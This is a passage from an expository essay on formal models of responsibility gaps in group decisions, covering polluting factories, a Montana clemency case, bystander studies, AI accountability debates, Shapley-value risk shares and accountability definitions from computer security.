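The theorem also assumes that everyone knows which point the process has reached. If they don't, Naumov and Tao hold an agent responsible only if it knew how to get the opposite result, a requirement they introduced for Bob and the straws. Gap-free mechanisms and elected dictatorships then no longer match exactly.

They define two kinds of dictator for this case. An epistemic dictator knows how to get Yes and knows how to get No. A semi-epistemic dictator knows how to get one of them and has an action or strategy that would get the other, but may not know which action or strategy that is. If every course of events passes through an epistemic dictator, the mechanism is gap-free. If a mechanism is gap-free, every course of events passes through at least a semi-epistemic dictator. The converse of each statement is false.

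An election decided by drawing straws shows why a semi-epistemic dictator is not enough. In 2017, two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws after their votes tied. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds the straws, and Bob can pull the left one, pull the right one, or give up and let Alice have the seat. Bob knows he can lose by giving up, but he doesn't know which straw would win him the seat. He is responsible if he wins, because he could have given up, but nobody is responsible if he loses.

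Oddly, the test clears him even if he loses by giving up his only chance, because he knew of no sure way to win. A best-effort test would hold him responsible.

Naumov and Tao construct a three-agent mechanism that is gap-free even though one of its courses of events never reaches an epistemic dictator, and the example doesn't depend on any agent forgetting anything. So a designer can sometimes do without an epistemic dictator, but providing one is the only simple method among these results that is certain to work. In practice, that means giving the final say to someone who has both the formal authority to decide and enough knowledge to bring about either result.

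### Checking a mechanism

Checking a small mechanism for gaps is easy. Shi shows that when agents take turns and the whole tree is written out, the time needed to answer any fixed question about responsibility grows only in proportion to the number of points in the tree. But if 30 agents each choose between two actions, the tree has more than a billion end points.

A formula can be much shorter. If factories a and b kill the fish only when both dump, the formula for the acceptable combinations is "not (a dumps and b dumps)". Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is for a designer who has only such a formula to check a mechanism in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order.

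The answer uses a scale of difficulty that starts from NP. Finding a small vertex cover is an NP problem because the question is whether some choice of points works, and anyone can quickly check a proposed choice. Some questions have more layers. "For every move, is there a good reply?" is in the class Π2, and "For every move, is there a reply that works against every further move?" is in Π3. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as everything else in it. Most computer scientists believe that each extra layer makes the hardest problems harder, but nobody has proved it.

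| What the designer wants to check | Number responsible for each bad outcome | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No diffusion | at most one | Π2-complete |
| No gaps | at least one | Π3-complete |
| Neither diffusion nor gaps | exactly one | Π2-complete |

A norm has no gaps if, for every harmful combination of actions, some agent had an alternative that would have prevented the harm for every choice the later agents might make. Checking this involves three layers (every, some, every). A norm has no diffusion if, for every harmful combination and every pair of alternatives that two agents might have taken, some later choice would have made at least one of them fail to prevent the harm. Checking this involves only two layers (every, some).

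Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for both problems is easier than checking for gaps alone, if the usual belief about the layers is right. If the first agent in the order with a sure way to prevent the harm fails to do so, and a later agent still could, a disaster could have two responsible agents. So in a mechanism with exactly one responsible agent for every disaster, that first agent's choice must settle the outcome. Later choices then make no difference, so there is no need to check them all, which removes the third layer.

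The responsible agent in such a mechanism is therefore always a dictator. That agent could have guaranteed safety but instead made the harm certain. Ann is in this position when she chooses last, and so is the driver in the yellow-light example, who brakes in front of a lorry that cannot stop. So a designer who insists on exactly one responsible agent gives someone the final say on every path to a bad outcome, even if there is only one such outcome.

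A mechanism is gap-free, however long its formula, if the last agent can always prevent the harm, whatever the earlier agents did. A designer who builds a mechanism this way doesn't need to check it for gaps. Jiang and Naumov conclude that nobody can design gap-free mechanisms by brute force, or by guessing one and then verifying it. This is too pessimistic for small groups, since a designer can check a mechanism for three dancers by hand, and even for large groups their results concern the hardest cases. The difficulty of checking matters more for an organisation that has inherited a complicated procedure and wants to know whether it has gaps.

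### Responsibility for the gap itself

When nobody is responsible for a bad outcome, somebody may still be responsible for that gap. This is called higher-order responsibility. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, a paper submitted to a conference never gets a review. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, there is a gap, and the chair is responsible for the gap. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, nobody is responsible for the gap either, so there is also a second-level gap.

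The formal definition works in rounds:

1. Start with all the action profiles in which the harm happens.
2. An agent is first-order responsible for one of these profiles if, given what the earlier agents did, it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the later agents did. Profiles with no such agent form the first-order gap.
3. An agent is second-order responsible for a profile in the first-order gap if it had an action that would have kept the result out of that gap, whatever the later agents did. Profiles with no such agent form the second-order gap, and so on.

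An agent can avoid a responsibility gap by making sure that someone is responsible for the harm if it happens, without having to prevent the harm itself.

Suppose three factories, A, B and C, each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. They decide in that order whether to dump it, and each sees what the earlier ones did. If only C dumps, it is first-order responsible, because it could have saved the fish by holding back. If A holds back but B dumps, nobody is first-order responsible, because B could not be sure that C would hold back, and C could do nothing once B had dumped. But B is second-order responsible, because if it had held back, C would have been first-order responsible for any disaster. If A dumps, B and C can no longer save the fish, and A is third-order responsible.

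| What happens | Number of profiles | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | 1 | C | first |
| A holds back and B dumps | 2 | B | second |
| A dumps | 4 | A | third |

One alternative is to hold groups responsible. If A holds back and the other two dump, B and C are the smallest group that could have saved the fish, by agreeing that neither would dump. Under a theory of group responsibility, they would share the blame. Under higher-order responsibility, only B is responsible. Jiang and Naumov see this as an advantage because it avoids diffusing responsibility, but several agents can also be higher-order responsible. When four factories choose days on the river in turn and the first three all pick day 1, the second and the third are both second-order responsible. Either could have picked another day, and then the fourth would have been responsible for any disaster.

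### The legislature and the clemency board

Shi introduced the hierarchy of gaps with a real case from Montana. In 1984, a court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison without parole for killing 17-year-old Kim Nees. Doubts about the evidence grew, and in 2014 his lawyer petitioned for clemency. The governor could grant it only if the state's clemency board recommended it. The governor supported Beach, but the board had made clear that it would refuse.

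With only the board and the governor involved, Shi's two tests together leave no gap. If the board refuses, it has seen to it that Beach stays in prison, because it could guarantee this from the start and its refusal removed the last chance of a different result. Shi proves that the two tests leave no gap whenever two agents take turns and the result was not inevitable. One of the agents must have removed the last chance of a different result. If that agent could guarantee the result throughout, it saw to the result. If there was a point when it could not, the other agent could have guaranteed the opposite then, and is counterfactually responsible.

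In December 2014, a member of the Montana House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. This added a third agent, the legislature, and created a responsibility gap. Suppose the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency. The board would no longer have seen to it that Beach stayed in prison, because at the start the legislature could have let the governor overrule the board. The legislature could not have guaranteed his release, since the governor might have refused, and the governor would have had no say once the bill failed.

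But the legislature could have prevented the gap by passing the bill, because the governor would then have decided alone and been responsible for whatever happened to Beach. The legislature is therefore responsible for the gap, and so is the board, which could have recommended clemency and left the decision to the governor. The House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

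Shi suggests that a first-order gap often means that managers have not assigned tasks clearly, while a second-order gap often means that the leadership has not defined the managers' roles. If nobody is responsible for an outcome, a useful next step is therefore to find out who could have arranged for somebody to be.

### How far up the search has to go

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents act once each, in a known order, and the harm was avoidable at the start, then somebody is responsible at order n or below, so the search for a responsible agent always ends. A designer willing to go up to order d is therefore sure to close every gap when there are at most d agents.

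The proof takes one harmless combination of actions and works backwards from the last agent. If everyone else has followed the combination, the last agent can prevent harm by completing it, and so is first-order responsible for any harm. If everyone before the last two agents has followed it, the second-to-last agent can avoid a first-order gap by following it too, because the last agent is then responsible for any harm. Each step back adds at most one order, so the argument reaches the first agent by order n.

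Shi had already proved that the search ends in any mechanism where agents take turns, even if they act more than once, but Shi's limit was much higher. With ten agents who each choose once between two actions, Shi's result guarantees no gap at order 1,023, and Jiang and Naumov's result lowers this to order 10.

This guarantee can fail if the agents decide at the same time. If the board and the governor vote on clemency simultaneously and both refuse, nobody is responsible at any order, because neither could have been sure of preventing the execution or of leaving the other responsible for it. If the board votes first and refuses, it is second-order responsible, because it could have supported the petition and left the governor responsible for the result.

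The gaps can close at a lower order than the guarantee specifies. Suppose factory A holds 20 kilograms of pollutant, while B and C hold 10 each. The fish then die if A dumps or if both B and C do. If only B and C dump, both are first-order responsible. If A dumps, it is second-order responsible, so two orders are enough for three agents.

For mechanisms described by a formula, checking whether the gaps close by order d is Π(2d+1)-complete. For d = 1, this is the three-layered check for ordinary gaps. Each further order adds two layers, because the designer must also check whether some agent had another action that would have avoided the previous gap for every later choice.

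### Can blame for the gap replace blame for the harm?

It would be a mistake for designers to stop worrying about ordinary gaps, even if someone always bears higher-order responsibility. Sometimes, though, blaming someone for a gap is appropriate.

The conference chair's job, for example, was to give every paper a reviewer, and failing to do so is a fault separate from a reviewer's failure to read a paper. It need not be a lesser fault because it affects the outcome only through other people. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that someone who intentionally brings about another person's free action by creating the conditions for it can be fully to blame for that action, though not necessarily the only one to blame. But this requires an intention that most people who leave gaps don't have. A legislature that keeps a bad clemency procedure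 usually doesn't intend the execution of an innocent prisoner.

In other cases, higher-order responsibility identifies the right agent but for the wrong reason. When factory A dumps 20 kilograms of pollutant, people would naturally blame it for killing the fish. Under the theory, A is instead to blame for failing to ensure that someone would be responsible for the fact that nobody was responsible for the fish. The family of an executed prisoner would similarly blame the board for refusing to spare him, and would hardly care that its refusal left the governor blameless. These cases suggest that the counterfactual test misses an ordinary kind of blame, which the NESS and best-effort tests capture more directly.

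In practice, a gap-free law also guarantees that some agent could have prevented each lawful disaster alone, while second-order responsibility guarantees only that some agent could have prevented the gap. If the board had supported the petition, the governor might still have refused it, and the prisoner would still have died, though someone would have been responsible for the death.

An agent that is held responsible only for gaps may therefore try to close them without reducing the harm. The easiest way is to appoint a scapegoat, for example by banning factory a from dumping on any day. That would protect the government from second-order responsibility but leave the river as dangerous as before.

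Finally, higher-order responsibility has the same weakness as NESS. Once the order is as high as the number of agents, somebody is responsible in every ordered mechanism in which the harm was avoidable, however bad the mechanism is. The order at which the gaps close is more informative than the fact that they close. If they close at the first order, every disaster had someone who could have prevented it alone. If they close only at the second, the designer knows that some disasters had no such person, and knows who could have changed that.

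For this reason, second-order responsibility makes more sense as a duty to repair the procedure than as a substitute for responsibility for the harm. The conference chair should assign the next paper properly, and a legislature should give someone the power to save the next innocent prisoner. Whether the chair or the legislature should also compensate the people already harmed depends on what each knew and could reasonably have done, which the order of responsibility does not measure.

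## Judging whether the responsible agent is fairly chosen

A rule with no gaps can still make the wrong agents responsible. The blame may fall on several people who each expected another to act, or on someone who could have prevented the harm in theory but not in practice. The rule's designer therefore also has to check whom it makes responsible.

### When several agents are responsible

In the standard example of diffusion, which Jiang and Naumov adapt from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, fish die only if two factories both dump their waste. If they do, both are responsible, but each can truthfully say that the fish would have lived if the other had not dumped. Jiang and Naumov call this a "circle of blame".

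This is a poor defence, since the other factory's failure doesn't change what the first could have done. More seriously, each factory may leave the problem to the other beforehand.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives the original version, which specifies amounts. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Suppose each company could dump only that amount or nothing. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, either company could have saved them, so both are responsible under the counterfactual test. If it takes 80, only A's waste is lethal by itself, so only A is responsible. If it takes 50, either company's waste is enough, so neither could have saved the fish alone and there is a gap.

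Banning A from dumping leaves exactly one responsible company in all three cases. If A dumps and the fish die, A has broken the law and is solely responsible. If only B dumps and the fish die, which can happen when the lethal amount is 50, B is solely responsible because holding back was a safe action. But when the lethal amount is 120, there is no gap even without the ban, and the ban forbids A from dumping alone even though doing so is harmless.

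The three factories on the river offer a similar choice. Under L3, which bans only factory a from dumping on day 1, b and c are both responsible for a lawful disaster. Suppose the government also bans b from dumping on day 1. That day is still safe for c, but b no longer has a safe action, so c alone is responsible if the fish die lawfully. (If all three dump on day 1, a and b have both broken the law, so the extra ban doesn't remove all diffusion.)

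The extra ban can make c more careful. In the earlier calculation for L3, b and c each lost 1 unit by dumping on day 1 and faced a penalty of 10 units if responsible for a disaster. Each relied partly on the other, and the fish died 4% of the time. If c is the only one with a safe action, and a and b pick day 2 or day 3 at random, c has a 1 in 4 chance of killing the fish by avoiding day 1. Its expected penalty is then 2.5 units, more than the 1 unit it loses by dumping on day 1, so c always dumps on day 1 and the fish live. But if c ignored the penalty and picked a day at random, the fish would die 1 time in 6, compared with 1 in 9 under L3.

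### What the bystander experiments found

Jiang and Naumov also link diffusion to the bystander effect, in which people who witness an emergency leave it to others to help. In the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what they took to be someone having an epileptic seizure. Some believed nobody else could hear it, and others believed one or four other people could. The more people they thought were listening, the less responsible they felt and the more slowly they reported the seizure.

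Psych Web's *Bystander apathy* gives response rates of 85% in groups of two, where the participant was the only person who could help, and 31% in groups of six. The participants could not see the other listeners, so they weren't just copying other people's calm, which makes diffusion of responsibility a plausible explanation.

These figures describe each person's chance of helping, but the victim needs only one helper. If five bystanders each had a 31% chance of responding and acted independently, at least one would respond about 84% of the time, almost the same as the 85% for a single bystander, though the help might come later.

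A later review, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), reported that many studies had found individuals less likely to help when others were present.

But an experiment by Peter Fischer and others, summarised by the British Psychological Society, found that the presence of another bystander greatly reduced helping in one situation and barely changed it in another. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with someone posing as another participant did. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two bystanders each acted independently at the rates for accompanied participants, the woman's chance of getting help would be about 12% when the man was small, compared with 50% from one person alone, and 64% when he was large, compared with 44%.

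It is hard to know how far these results apply to factories, because the participants hadn't caused the emergency and no law penalized them for ignoring it. The experiments suggest that a designer should worry more about diffusion when the danger looks minor, because people are more willing to leave it to someone else. A second agent with a safe action is a useful backup if the first is ill or makes a mistake, so a designer shouldn't insist on one responsible agent in every case. But the designer should avoid letting several agents share a single penalty, because that gives each of them less reason to act.

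### When each agent answers for only part of the outcome

Responsibility can also be fragmented, Braham and van Hees's term for cases where different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. In the doctor and dentist example, suppose the doctor prescribes drug X and the dentist gives painkiller P, which is dangerous when taken with X. The doctor is responsible for the patient taking X and the dentist for the patient taking P, but if no law is in force, neither is responsible for the combination under the counterfactual test.

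Braham and van Hees's 2018 theorem is about committees whose members simultaneously judge options by criteria fixed in advance. As Jiang and Naumov describe it, any procedure in this setting that avoids both gaps and fragmentation must be a dictatorship.

The requirement to avoid fragmentation matters a great deal here. Suppose a university will hire a candidate only if Ann finds the teaching good enough and Bob finds the research good enough, and each of them alone settles their own question. Somebody is then responsible for each judgement, and neither Ann nor Bob can guarantee that the university hires the candidate. But responsibility is fragmented, because no one person answers for both judgements. A person who had to answer for both, whichever way each went, would need control over both and would then be a dictator.

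A gap-free law needn't meet such a strong requirement, because it needs a responsible agent only for prohibited outcomes. Shi and Naumov's definition of a safe action also prevents one kind of fragmentation. Suppose the government prohibits every outcome in which the fish die or the drinking water becomes unsafe. A safe action then has to prevent both harms, so if a disaster happens without anyone breaking the law, an agent who could have taken a safe action but didn't is responsible for all of it.

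Fragmentation is sometimes harmless. If a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient and a pharmacist separately supplies the wrong drug, each should answer for their own mistake. A designer needs to prevent fragmentation when the harm comes from the combination, as with the drug and the painkiller.

### When an unrelated offence attracts the blame

Under Shi and Naumov's definitions, an agent who takes a banned action is legally responsible for any prohibited outcome that follows, even if the action did not contribute to that outcome. Suppose a fourth factory opens on the river and the law bans it from dumping on day 1. It dumps that day anyway, and the other three dump on day 2 and kill the fish. The fourth factory is legally responsible for the dead fish, although its waste went into the river a day earlier.

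Its offence also clears any other factory that lawfully passed up a safe action, just as factory a's offence cleared the sluice keeper. The law is gap-free, but the agent it holds responsible made no difference to the outcome.

A sensible correction is for the designer to ignore the offence if the disaster would have happened whichever lawful action the lawbreaker had taken. This applies both to deciding whom to blame for the disaster and to deciding whether to excuse anyone else. The offender can still pay a fine for dumping on the wrong day.

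### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This person is usually the operator closest to the accident, and blaming them protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

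A principal agent can end up in the same position, because the definition of a safe action doesn't cover how burdensome the action is, whether the agent knows about it, or whether a real person could carry it out.

Suppose factory c can save the fish by dumping on day 1, but this requires halting production at a cost of a million pounds, and the fish are worth a tenth of that. Halting production would do more harm than good, so blaming c for a disaster would mean blaming it for making the better choice. The designer can check for this by asking whether they would want the agent to take the safe action. If not, they should look for a cheaper safe action or have the other factories contribute to the cost.

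Lack of knowledge is a more obvious excuse, but it can be hard to spot when the information is technically available. A company might give an employee a thousand pages of automated decisions to approve each day, along with everything needed to check them. If checking one page takes ten minutes, the employee can check only 48 pages in an eight-hour day. Rejecting a harmful decision is a safe action for the employee only if they had time to find it.

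A safe action can also be available only in theory. Suppose a model holds the safety driver in an automated car responsible for not braking, because braking would prevent a collision. If the danger becomes visible two seconds before impact, and a driver who has spent an hour watching the car drive itself takes three seconds to react, the driver cannot brake in time. The company should test ordinary drivers under realistic conditions before calling braking a safe action. If only one in ten brakes in time, the rule is gap-free in the model but leaves a gap in practice, because most drivers could not have prevented the collision.

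The designer should also check whether the model leaves anyone out. If it includes the safety driver but not the manufacturer, it can't assign responsibility to the manufacturer. Adding a choice for the manufacturer, such as whether to fit automatic brakes that would reliably have stopped the car, might make both responsible. This would increase diffusion but be fairer than blaming only the driver.

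Shi and Naumov call a law fair if it never bans an action for one agent while allowing it for another. A law can be fair in this sense and still put all the responsibility for lawful disasters on one agent, as happens to the single free factory in the six-factory timetable.

### Whether every gap needs closing

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Their arguments mostly concern AI systems but also apply to gaps in group decisions.

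John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are valuable. In a tragic choice, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator, something terrible happens whatever anyone does. Answering for the result can be a heavy burden for a person, so it may be better to let a machine choose and accept that nobody is to blame.

The best argument against accepting a responsibility gap in tragic choices is that many of them result from earlier decisions that were not tragic. If a hospital bought too few ventilators to save money, accepting that no one is responsible for the choice at the bedside could let the managers avoid scrutiny. A designer can include the purchase in the model and check whether the managers had a safe action available then.

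But Danaher is right about harm that nobody could have prevented at any stage. Shi and Naumov's definitions lead to the same conclusion. If every combination of actions is harmful, then harm occurs even when everyone obeys the law. The only way to close the gap is to ban everything some agent could do, which makes that agent a scapegoat, as happened to the factory that could not obey the law.

Danaher's earlier work on the "retribution gap" gives a reason to decide in advance who is responsible. The gap arises when people want to punish someone for harm that a robot caused, but nobody deserves punishment. They may then try to punish whoever was nearest. A rule that names a suitable agent beforehand makes this less likely.

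Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. He thinks we hold one another responsible in several ways, not all of which require finding someone to blame for the past. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, credit him with a forward-looking form of responsibility, which is about putting things right. After the fish die under L4, which has no bans, the government could still tell the factories to restock the river and agree on a timetable.

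This would be useful, but it wouldn't give any factory a way to save the fish the first time. L3 does, and it lets each factory know before it acts whether it will have to answer for a lawful disaster. Assigning someone the repair work afterwards doesn't help much if the harm is irreversible.

Peter Königs questions whether responsibility gaps are a serious problem even if they exist. Tibebu and Shemtaga place him among the writers who think existing institutions can handle such gaps. For example, insurance can pay people when lightning burns down their homes, even though nobody is responsible.

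The best argument against relying on a public fund for compensation is that it may leave nobody with a reason to prevent the harm. If the fund pays for dead fish whatever the factories do, the factories have no financial reason to coordinate. Closing the gap at least gives one of them a sure way to prevent the harm and a reason to use it. Königs's position is still reasonable where the loss is small and insurable, because the extra bans may cost more than the harm they prevent.

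A responsibility gap is worth closing when a rule can give someone a safe action they could realistically take without an unreasonable burden. Otherwise, closing the gap changes who gets blamed without making anyone safer.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga's preprint, from April 2026, makes a much stronger claim, that some gaps are impossible to close fairly. It considers groups of humans and AI systems that influence one another in a loop. For example, an AI system might recommend a treatment, a doctor might respond, and a diagnostic system might then learn from the response. According to its main theorem, once the AI systems in such a loop are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility can satisfy four axioms:

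| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | An agent has a share of responsibility only if its action affected the chance of the outcome |
| Foreseeability bound | An agent's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given its own action and what it knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one agent's share reaches some minimum level |
| Completeness | All the shares add up to 1 |

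Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the system acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let L be the lowest product among the AI systems in loops with humans. The threshold for L is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of agents in the smallest loop, so it is about 0.67 when that loop has three agents.

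The proof picks an outcome that only the agents in the loop can affect, so by attributability only they can have shares of the responsibility. By a lemma, none of them can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − L. The foreseeability bound then limits each share to at most 1 − L, so the n shares total at most n(1 − L). If L is above the threshold, this total is less than 1, which violates completeness. With three agents and L = 0.7, for example, the shares total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

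The lemma is the weak point. It takes a limit on how much information an agent has about the outcome and applies it to the probability the agent can give that outcome, which is a different quantity. If an outcome happens 95% of the time whatever an agent does, someone who knows only this rate can correctly give it a 95% probability. According to the lemma, that probability would have to be 0 at full autonomy. A formula in the paper's appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but the lemma leaves this out.

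The axioms can also conflict in an ordinary road accident with no AI involved. Suppose a driver knowingly takes a 1% risk of hitting a pedestrian and hits one, and nobody else contributed. The foreseeability bound limits the driver's share of the responsibility to 0.01, but completeness requires it to be 1. The mistake is to equate foreseeing a risk with thinking the harm likely. We blame a drunk driver for a death because the danger was obvious, even though most drunk drivers' trips don't kill anyone.

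Tibebu and Shemtaga say that fair ways of dividing responsibility always exist below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, which they justify with the NESS test. But that test identifies what caused an outcome, not how likely anyone thought it was. For example, the driver caused the accident but gave it a probability of only 1%.

They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found a perfectly sharp threshold. This adds little evidence, because they calculated the missing share of responsibility with the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that the experiments check only internal consistency. Their medical and financial examples use invented autonomy scores.

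Even if the theorem were right, it wouldn't rule out gap-free laws, which require one responsible agent and no division into shares of responsibility. Factory c only has to know that day 1 is safe if the other factories obey, and doesn't have to predict what they will do. Similarly, a doctor who can reliably stop a particular dangerous treatment doesn't need to predict everything else the AI systems might do.

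Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest holding groups accountable where individual shares fall short. They propose mathematical functions that can give a group more responsibility than its members have separately. For instance, two agents might each have a share of 0.3 and hold the remaining 0.4 as a pair. They leave the details to a companion paper.

This describes joint action well, but somebody still has to decide who bears the pair's 0.4. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is also mentioned as a possible tool. It divides the whole amount between individuals, so the theorem's limit would still apply if the foreseeability bound held for each of them.

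### Dividing responsibility by degree

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value without a foreseeability bound. In their example, two automated vehicles approach a junction in the snow and will crash unless at least one stops. If a vehicle brakes, it may still fail to stop, with a 20% chance for the first vehicle and 60% for the second. Neither brakes, and they crash.

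Under Shi and Naumov's test nobody would be responsible, because neither vehicle could be sure of preventing the crash. Mu and Najib instead work out how much each vehicle's choice raised the risk:

1. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
2. If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6. If only the first had braked, it would have been 0.2.
3. With neither braking, it was 1.
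4. The first vehicle's decision not to brake raised the risk by 0.48 (from 0.12 to 0.6) if the second braked, and by 0.8 (from 0.2 to 1) if it didn't. The average is 0.64.
5. The same calculation for the second vehicle gives 0.08 and 0.4, with an average of 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88, because a risk of 0.12 was unavoidable. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and that an agent who makes no difference gets none.

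Under an older measure, which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004, degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates the measure with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five votes would have to change before any one of the remaining votes became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6, and the degrees add up to 11/6.

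Halpern's polluting companies show how the two measures differ:

| Amount that kills the fish | Responsible under the counterfactual test | Chockler and Halpern's degrees | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B | A 1, B 1 | A ½, B ½ |
| 80 kg | A | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |
| 50 kg | nobody | A ½, B ½ | A ½, B ½ |

Shapley shares are the same whether it took both companies to kill the fish or either alone would have been enough. That may be convenient for splitting a bill, but it means the shares can't distinguish diffusion from a gap. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can. At 120 kilograms each company is fully responsible, and the other's responsibility does not reduce its own.

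With a threshold of 80 kilograms, B's waste makes no difference, yet Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause. He suggests using degree of blame, the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. Suppose B thought A was equally likely to dump 30 kilograms or 100. If A dumped 30, B's 60 would bring the total to 90 and kill the fish, making B fully responsible. If A dumped 100, B's waste would make no difference. B's degree of blame is therefore one half, whatever A actually did.

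Degrees of responsibility are a poor way to check a law for gaps. Whenever the agents could have prevented a disaster together, their Shapley shares add up to more than 0, so at least one agent always has a positive share. Under L4, the three factories that dump on the same day each get a share of one third, although none of them had a better day to choose. A designer should therefore check for gaps with a stricter test and use degrees afterwards, for example to divide the cost of restocking the river.

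An agent can also reduce its share of responsibility by being careless. If the second vehicle had no working brakes, its decision not to brake would make no difference, so its share would fall from 0.24 to 0 and the first vehicle's would rise to 0.8. The shares are fair only if the model starts early enough to include the owner's decision to drive without brakes.

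## Making sure the responsible agent can be identified

The theorems about gap-free laws show that every disaster has a responsible agent, but they don't help an inspector find out who it is.

On the original river, the inspector only needs to know when the fish died. If they died on day 1, all three factories must have dumped that day. Under L1, which bans factory a from dumping on day 1, that is enough to convict a.

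With a fourth factory, dumping by any three of the four kills the fish. Suppose the law lets factories a and b dump, but not c and d. If the fish die, at least three factories dumped, so at least one of c and d broke the law. The inspector can't tell which from the dead fish, and each can deny it. To name the offender, the inspector needs a record of the dumping, such as photographs of lorries at the river; a way to link each entry to a factory, such as the lorries' number plates; and a method of judging that never convicts a factory that obeyed the law.

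A judge needs more complete records to assign responsibility for a lawful disaster than for an offence. A single photograph of factory d dumping on day 1 proves its offence, even if every other record is lost. But an agent is counterfactually responsible only if nobody broke the law, so the judge also has to know what the other agents did.

For example, suppose a gap-free law for the four factories bans b and c from dumping on day 1, a on day 2, and b on day 3. Only d has a safe action, dumping on day 1. The fish die on day 2, and the inspector can prove only that b and d dumped that day. If c was the third factory, nobody broke the law and d is responsible. If it was a, then a broke the law and d is excused. The inspector therefore needs a record of which other factory dumped to determine whether d is responsible.

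### The security definition of accountability

In computer security, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a definition of accountability that includes a judge. They designed it for tasks such as voting, auctions and contract signing, where people have to rely on notaries or authorities that might cheat. A protocol for each task sets out what every party should do, and the judge examines what happened and gives a verdict.

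In the definition described in *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015), the designer first lists which parties the judge may blame for which kinds of event. Relative to that list, the judge must be complete, meaning that every violation leads to a verdict against someone, and fair, meaning that no verdict blames an honest party. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a judge who always blames the same party is complete and one who never blames anyone is fair.

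Küsters and colleagues applied the definition to existing protocols for the three tasks. They found that one protocol was unusable in practice and proposed a repair.

| Gap-free law | Accountable protocol |
|---|---|
| Prohibited outcome | Violation of a security property, such as a correct vote count |
| Set of banned actions | Prescribed behaviour for each party |
| Taking a banned action | Deviating from the protocol |
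| Every prohibited outcome has a responsible agent | Every violation leads to a verdict against someone (completeness) |
| No equivalent | No verdict blames an honest party (fairness) |
| Lawfully passing up a safe action | No equivalent |

The last row shows the biggest difference. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (2020) uses a version of the definition in which the security property must hold if everyone follows the protocol. The protocol is therefore like a useful law, and a violation of the property always means that someone deviated. Under L3, the fish can die on day 2 without anyone breaking the law, so a judge who is fair in this sense could not blame b or c.

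A judge for L3 could work in two stages. It would first look for offenders, and it would name the agents who had passed up a safe action only if the records showed that there were no offenders. It would sometimes blame an obedient agent, but never one that had no sure way to prevent the harm.

Security researchers also weigh prevention against accountability, much as Shi and Naumov weigh useful laws against gap-free ones. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, call a property preventive if nobody can break it as long as certain assumptions hold. Accountability only ensures that the judge can identify someone who broke it, but it may need simpler components and fewer assumptions. Even L1 is not preventive by this standard, because factories can disobey it, whereas a locked valve on each factory's waste pipe would be. The two approaches can be combined, so that if a lock fails, the judge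 can still identify a violator.

### How precise a verdict has to be

Graf and colleagues write verdicts as logical formulas, such as "c misbehaved" against an individual, or the weaker "c or d misbehaved" against a group. Both verdicts are fair if c is guilty. But the government can't tell from the weaker one which factory to fine, and fining both might punish an innocent one. A law that is gap-free on paper can therefore have a gap in practice if the evidence supports only group verdicts.

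The evidence also determines who can act as judge. A public judge uses only information that everyone can see, so anyone can repeat the reasoning. A local judge can also use private knowledge. For example, a voter knows that she submitted a ballot and can see that it is missing from the published list, but others have only her word that she submitted it. Graf and colleagues also describe a "mandated" judge, an outside auditor who relies on evidence that the participants hand over.

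Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021), in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, count a party as misbehaving only if its deviation causes the violation. By this definition, the fourth factory in the earlier example did not misbehave, even though it broke the law by dumping a day before the other three killed the fish.

However, a judge can't always find every misbehaving party. Suppose only a and b may dump on day 1, but all four factories do. If c was going to dump anyway, the fish would have died even if d had obeyed. But if c had privately promised to dump only if d did, d's obedience would have saved them. The judge can't see private promises, and Künnemann and colleagues prove that this makes it impossible in general to name all the misbehaving parties. They suggest weaker definitions that ignore such promises. A gap-free law avoids the problem because it needs only one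 proven offender.

### A worked example from blockchains

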